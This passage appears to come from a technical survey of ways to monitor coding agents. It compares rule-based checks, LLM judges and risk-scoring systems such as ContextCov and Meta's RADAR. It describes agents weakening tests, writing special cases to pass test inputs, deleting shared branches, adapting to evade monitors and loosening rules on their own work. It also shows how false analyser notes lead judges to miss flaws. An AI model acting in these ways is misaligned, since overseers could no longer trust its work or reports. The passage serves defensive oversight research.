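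A model can write rules about an agent's behaviour too. Sharma's ContextCov uses language models to rewrite each of a project's written instructions as a self-contained statement, then write a program that enforces it. Some of these programs intercept shell commands, while others inspect syntax trees or the dependencies between parts of the project. A few instructions are too vague to enforce with a program, such as a ban on using another component's stored settings without a proper interface. For those, ContextCov uses a judge, whose verdict produces only a warning.

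Sharma tested the system on 300 repair tasks from 12 Python projects. It produced 788 checks, and an agent running on GPT-5.2 had up to five rounds to correct the violations they found. At the end, 88.3% of its code changes had no violations. The figure was 67.0% for an agent that received only the written instructions, and 50.3% for one that also got comments from a language model reviewer.

This comparison favours ContextCov, because its agent had received feedback from the same checks that scored the final code. When Sharma used the language model reviewer to score the results instead, the agent that had received the reviewer's comments did best, with 50.3% of its changes free of complaints compared with about 30% for the other agents. The paper reports 151 clean changes out of 300 for that agent under both measures, with the same average number of violations, so one set of figures may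 be a copying error.

The projects' own tests are a more independent measure. By that measure, the agent solved 57.3% of the tasks with ContextCov, compared with 53.0% with instructions alone and 52.3% with the reviewer. Both differences are narrowly statistically significant, with no correction for multiple comparisons. Most of ContextCov's checks run without a language model once they exist, and producing feedback took 28 seconds per task on average, compared with 134 for the reviewer.

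The main risk is that the model translates an instruction wrongly. People checked 384 of the violations that ContextCov found in existing code, and about 17% weren't real. Some errors come from lost context. If "use pytest" (a testing tool) appears under a heading about one part of the project, a check that ignores the heading would apply it everywhere. Sharma's system keeps the headings to prevent this, but it deliberately interprets unclear instructions strictly. For instance, it turns "use pnpm" into a ban on three competing tools throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one directory.

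People soon notice when a check is too strict, because it blocks legitimate work, but they may not notice when it is too narrow and misses violations. Sharma's sample included only violations that the checks had reported, so it can't be used to estimate how many they missed. A wrongly translated rule also causes the same mistake in every session, whereas a judge that reads the original instruction might interpret it correctly the next time.

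A developer can read a rule once before using it, and ContextCov stores its checks in a file for this purpose. Sharma suggests that an agent that runs into a badly written rule could propose a correction to the instructions. A person would need to approve the change, because otherwise the agent could loosen the rules on its own work.

### Program analysis as evidence for a judge

Program analysis can provide information about the code to a judge instead of giving a verdict. *Democratizing Agent Deployment Safety*, presented at ICML 2026, describes a monitor for code that configures computer systems. The monitor examines both the changed lines and how they alter the flow of control and data. Ghosh similarly concluded from Truthgate that a host record works better as evidence for a judge than as the basis for fixed rules.

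Giving a language model notes from a static analyser doesn't always help it judge code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for vulnerabilities in pairs of C and C++ functions, one flawed and one repaired. The models received the function either alone or with the analyser's notes, such as a note that the code always checks a length before copying data. Correct notes improved accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which is compatible with no improvement.

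False notes did more damage, but the effect depended on what they claimed. When a note wrongly stated that the flawed function contained the missing check, detection of real vulnerabilities fell by 11 points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. When a note wrongly stated that the repaired function lacked a check, accuracy never fell significantly and often rose. The models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it, but they were much less likely to question a note that described the code as safe.

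When an agent monitor includes a rule-based analyser, a result of "no findings" can look like evidence that the code is safe. Tang and colleagues found that Semgrep often reports success after skipping some code. A language model judge that receives "no findings" from such a run may check the skipped code less carefully.

Telling the model to treat the notes sceptically didn't reliably solve the problem. The best wording raised accuracy by 18 points on one set of functions but didn't help on another. Checking each note against the code in a separate request, and then showing the model which notes were wrong, worked better and recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model on 300 new pairs. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

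Liu and Gao found that correct notes helped only a little, whereas Wu and colleagues found that a judge benefited greatly from a report of a command's effects. A likely explanation is that the notes described code the model could already read, while the report contained facts that were missing from the command. Program analysis should therefore help a judge most when it supplies decisive information the judge doesn't already have, such as facts from another file or from the results of a run.

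### Risk scores that decide which changes need a person

Teams can also use rules and judges to decide where people should spend their time. At Meta, the average developer submitted 51% more code changes per month than a year earlier, and coding agents accounted for over 80% of the increase. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some changes without human review.

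RADAR first applies fixed rules that exclude, for example, changes to open-source code and to code covered by financial reporting law. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a serious failure in live use. The estimate must be in the safest half of all changes if the change comes from an approved automated task with a good safety record, and normally in the safest 5% if a person wrote it. Finally, a language model reads the code and must classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

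If any of these layers flags a change, the change goes to a person. RADAR therefore works like a pair of monitors where a flag from either is enough, which gives high recall but many false alarms. False alarms do little harm here because they only send a change to the human review it would have had anyway.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it merged caused serious failures a fiftieth as often as other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often.

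Those ratios are weak evidence of how well RADAR reviews code, because it selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give the example of a threshold that flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause serious failures. If a million changes caused 1,000 such failures, the riskiest 100,000 would cause 600 of them, or 6 per 1,000 changes, and the other 900,000 would cause 400, or 0.44 per 1,000. The riskiest group would fail 13.5 times as often as the rest even if nobody reviewed anything. RADAR's usual thresholds are stricter, and its other rules also exclude sensitive code, so selection could explain most or all of the fiftyfold difference.

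The calculation also counts reversals and failures among all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't merge. If some of those were never merged at all, they couldn't be reversed, so including them makes the rate look lower.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. They add that experts examined the failures and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, though their note on this is brief. That conclusion is more relevant than the ratios, but it relies on hindsight. Meta could test it better by sending a random sample of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers and counting the problems they find.

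### Five questions for choosing an arrangement

A rule is usually enough when someone can state the forbidden behaviour exactly and the monitor receives the necessary events. The rule against pushing untested code, for example, needs no judge. Often a rule can express only part of the problem. It can still help if every bad case has the same visible sign, because the judge then has to review only the cases the rule flags. If a broad rule catches all bad cases and flags 20% of harmless ones, adding it before the judge from the earlier example keeps recall at 90% and cuts the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.2%, assuming the rule's false alarms are independent of the judge's. If the bad cases share no visible sign, the judge has to read everything.

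When missing a bad action would do serious harm, the developer should let either monitor stop it, or use a boundary that makes it impossible. Requiring both monitors to agree before stopping an action avoids needless interruptions if a miss would do little harm.

The number of actions a judge reviews affects both the cost of judging and the number of false alarms. In OpenAI's example, the sandbox left the judge only 7.2% of actions to review. A judge that runs once per session, on the final code change, can read much more than one that has to approve every command in advance.

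The precision a monitor needs also depends on how its alarms are used. Alarms sent to developers need high precision, because a developer who gets many false alarms may stop reading them. An agent can usually retry after a mistaken denial, so a false alarm does less harm there, though still some. If the flags serve only to estimate how common misconduct is, low precision is acceptable if the error rates are known.

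Finally, the agent might adapt to the monitor. If it does, a list of forbidden commands is a poor choice, and a narrow permission enforced by the operating system holds up better. If the monitor's verdicts influence training, the developer also needs a separate check that isn't part of the reward, because training against rules and judges can make both less accurate.

| Question | Case A: weakened test | Case B: special case for a test input | Case C: deleted shared branches |
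|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rule state it exactly? | It can find changed tests but not always weakened ones | No | It can find remote deletions but not unwanted ones |
| How costly is a miss? | Moderate before merging | Moderate before merging | High, because the loss may be permanent |
| How much must a judge read? | Only changes to tests | Every code change, once | Only requests to delete something remote |
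| Who receives the alarm? | The agent, then the reviewer | The agent, then the reviewer | The agent or the user, before the deletion |
| Where might the agent adapt? | Mainly in training | Mainly in training | After a denial, by trying another route |

For case A, a broad rule works best, with a judge to sort its hits. The rule should select every session in which a test changed, even if the agent later reversed the change. In training or on a benchmark, a fixed boundary works better still. If the grader restores the original tests before it runs them, as it did for FrogNano, weakening those tests can't improve the score. Ordinary projects can't always do this because developers often want the agent to update the tests. As a precaution, RADAR excludes automated tasks with "test" in their names, so that people review changes to testing code.

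Case B needs a judge to review every code change. A special case written to satisfy a test can look exactly like a legitimate one, so a rule that selects suspicious changes would miss too many of the cheats, as Ghosh's rules did. Program analysis is more useful here as a source of evidence. The harness could run the function on inputs the agent has never seen and give the results to the judge. The judge would still have to decide whether a failure comes from cheating or an honest mistake, but it could show the reviewer a specific wrong answer.

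Case C needs a boundary, because a review after the session can't undo the deletion. The agent should be able to delete branches on the user's machine but need approval for anything on the shared server. A judge can approve a deletion that the user has clearly requested, but "clean up old branches" isn't clear enough. If the judge had the same miss rate as Auto-review on overeager actions, it would allow about one in ten unwanted deletions. A rule that always requires the user's approval would stop those too, but the user would have to answer a question each time. If 80 of every 100 users who write this request mean only their own machine, four in five of those questions would prevent a mistake, a far higher share than for most approval prompts.
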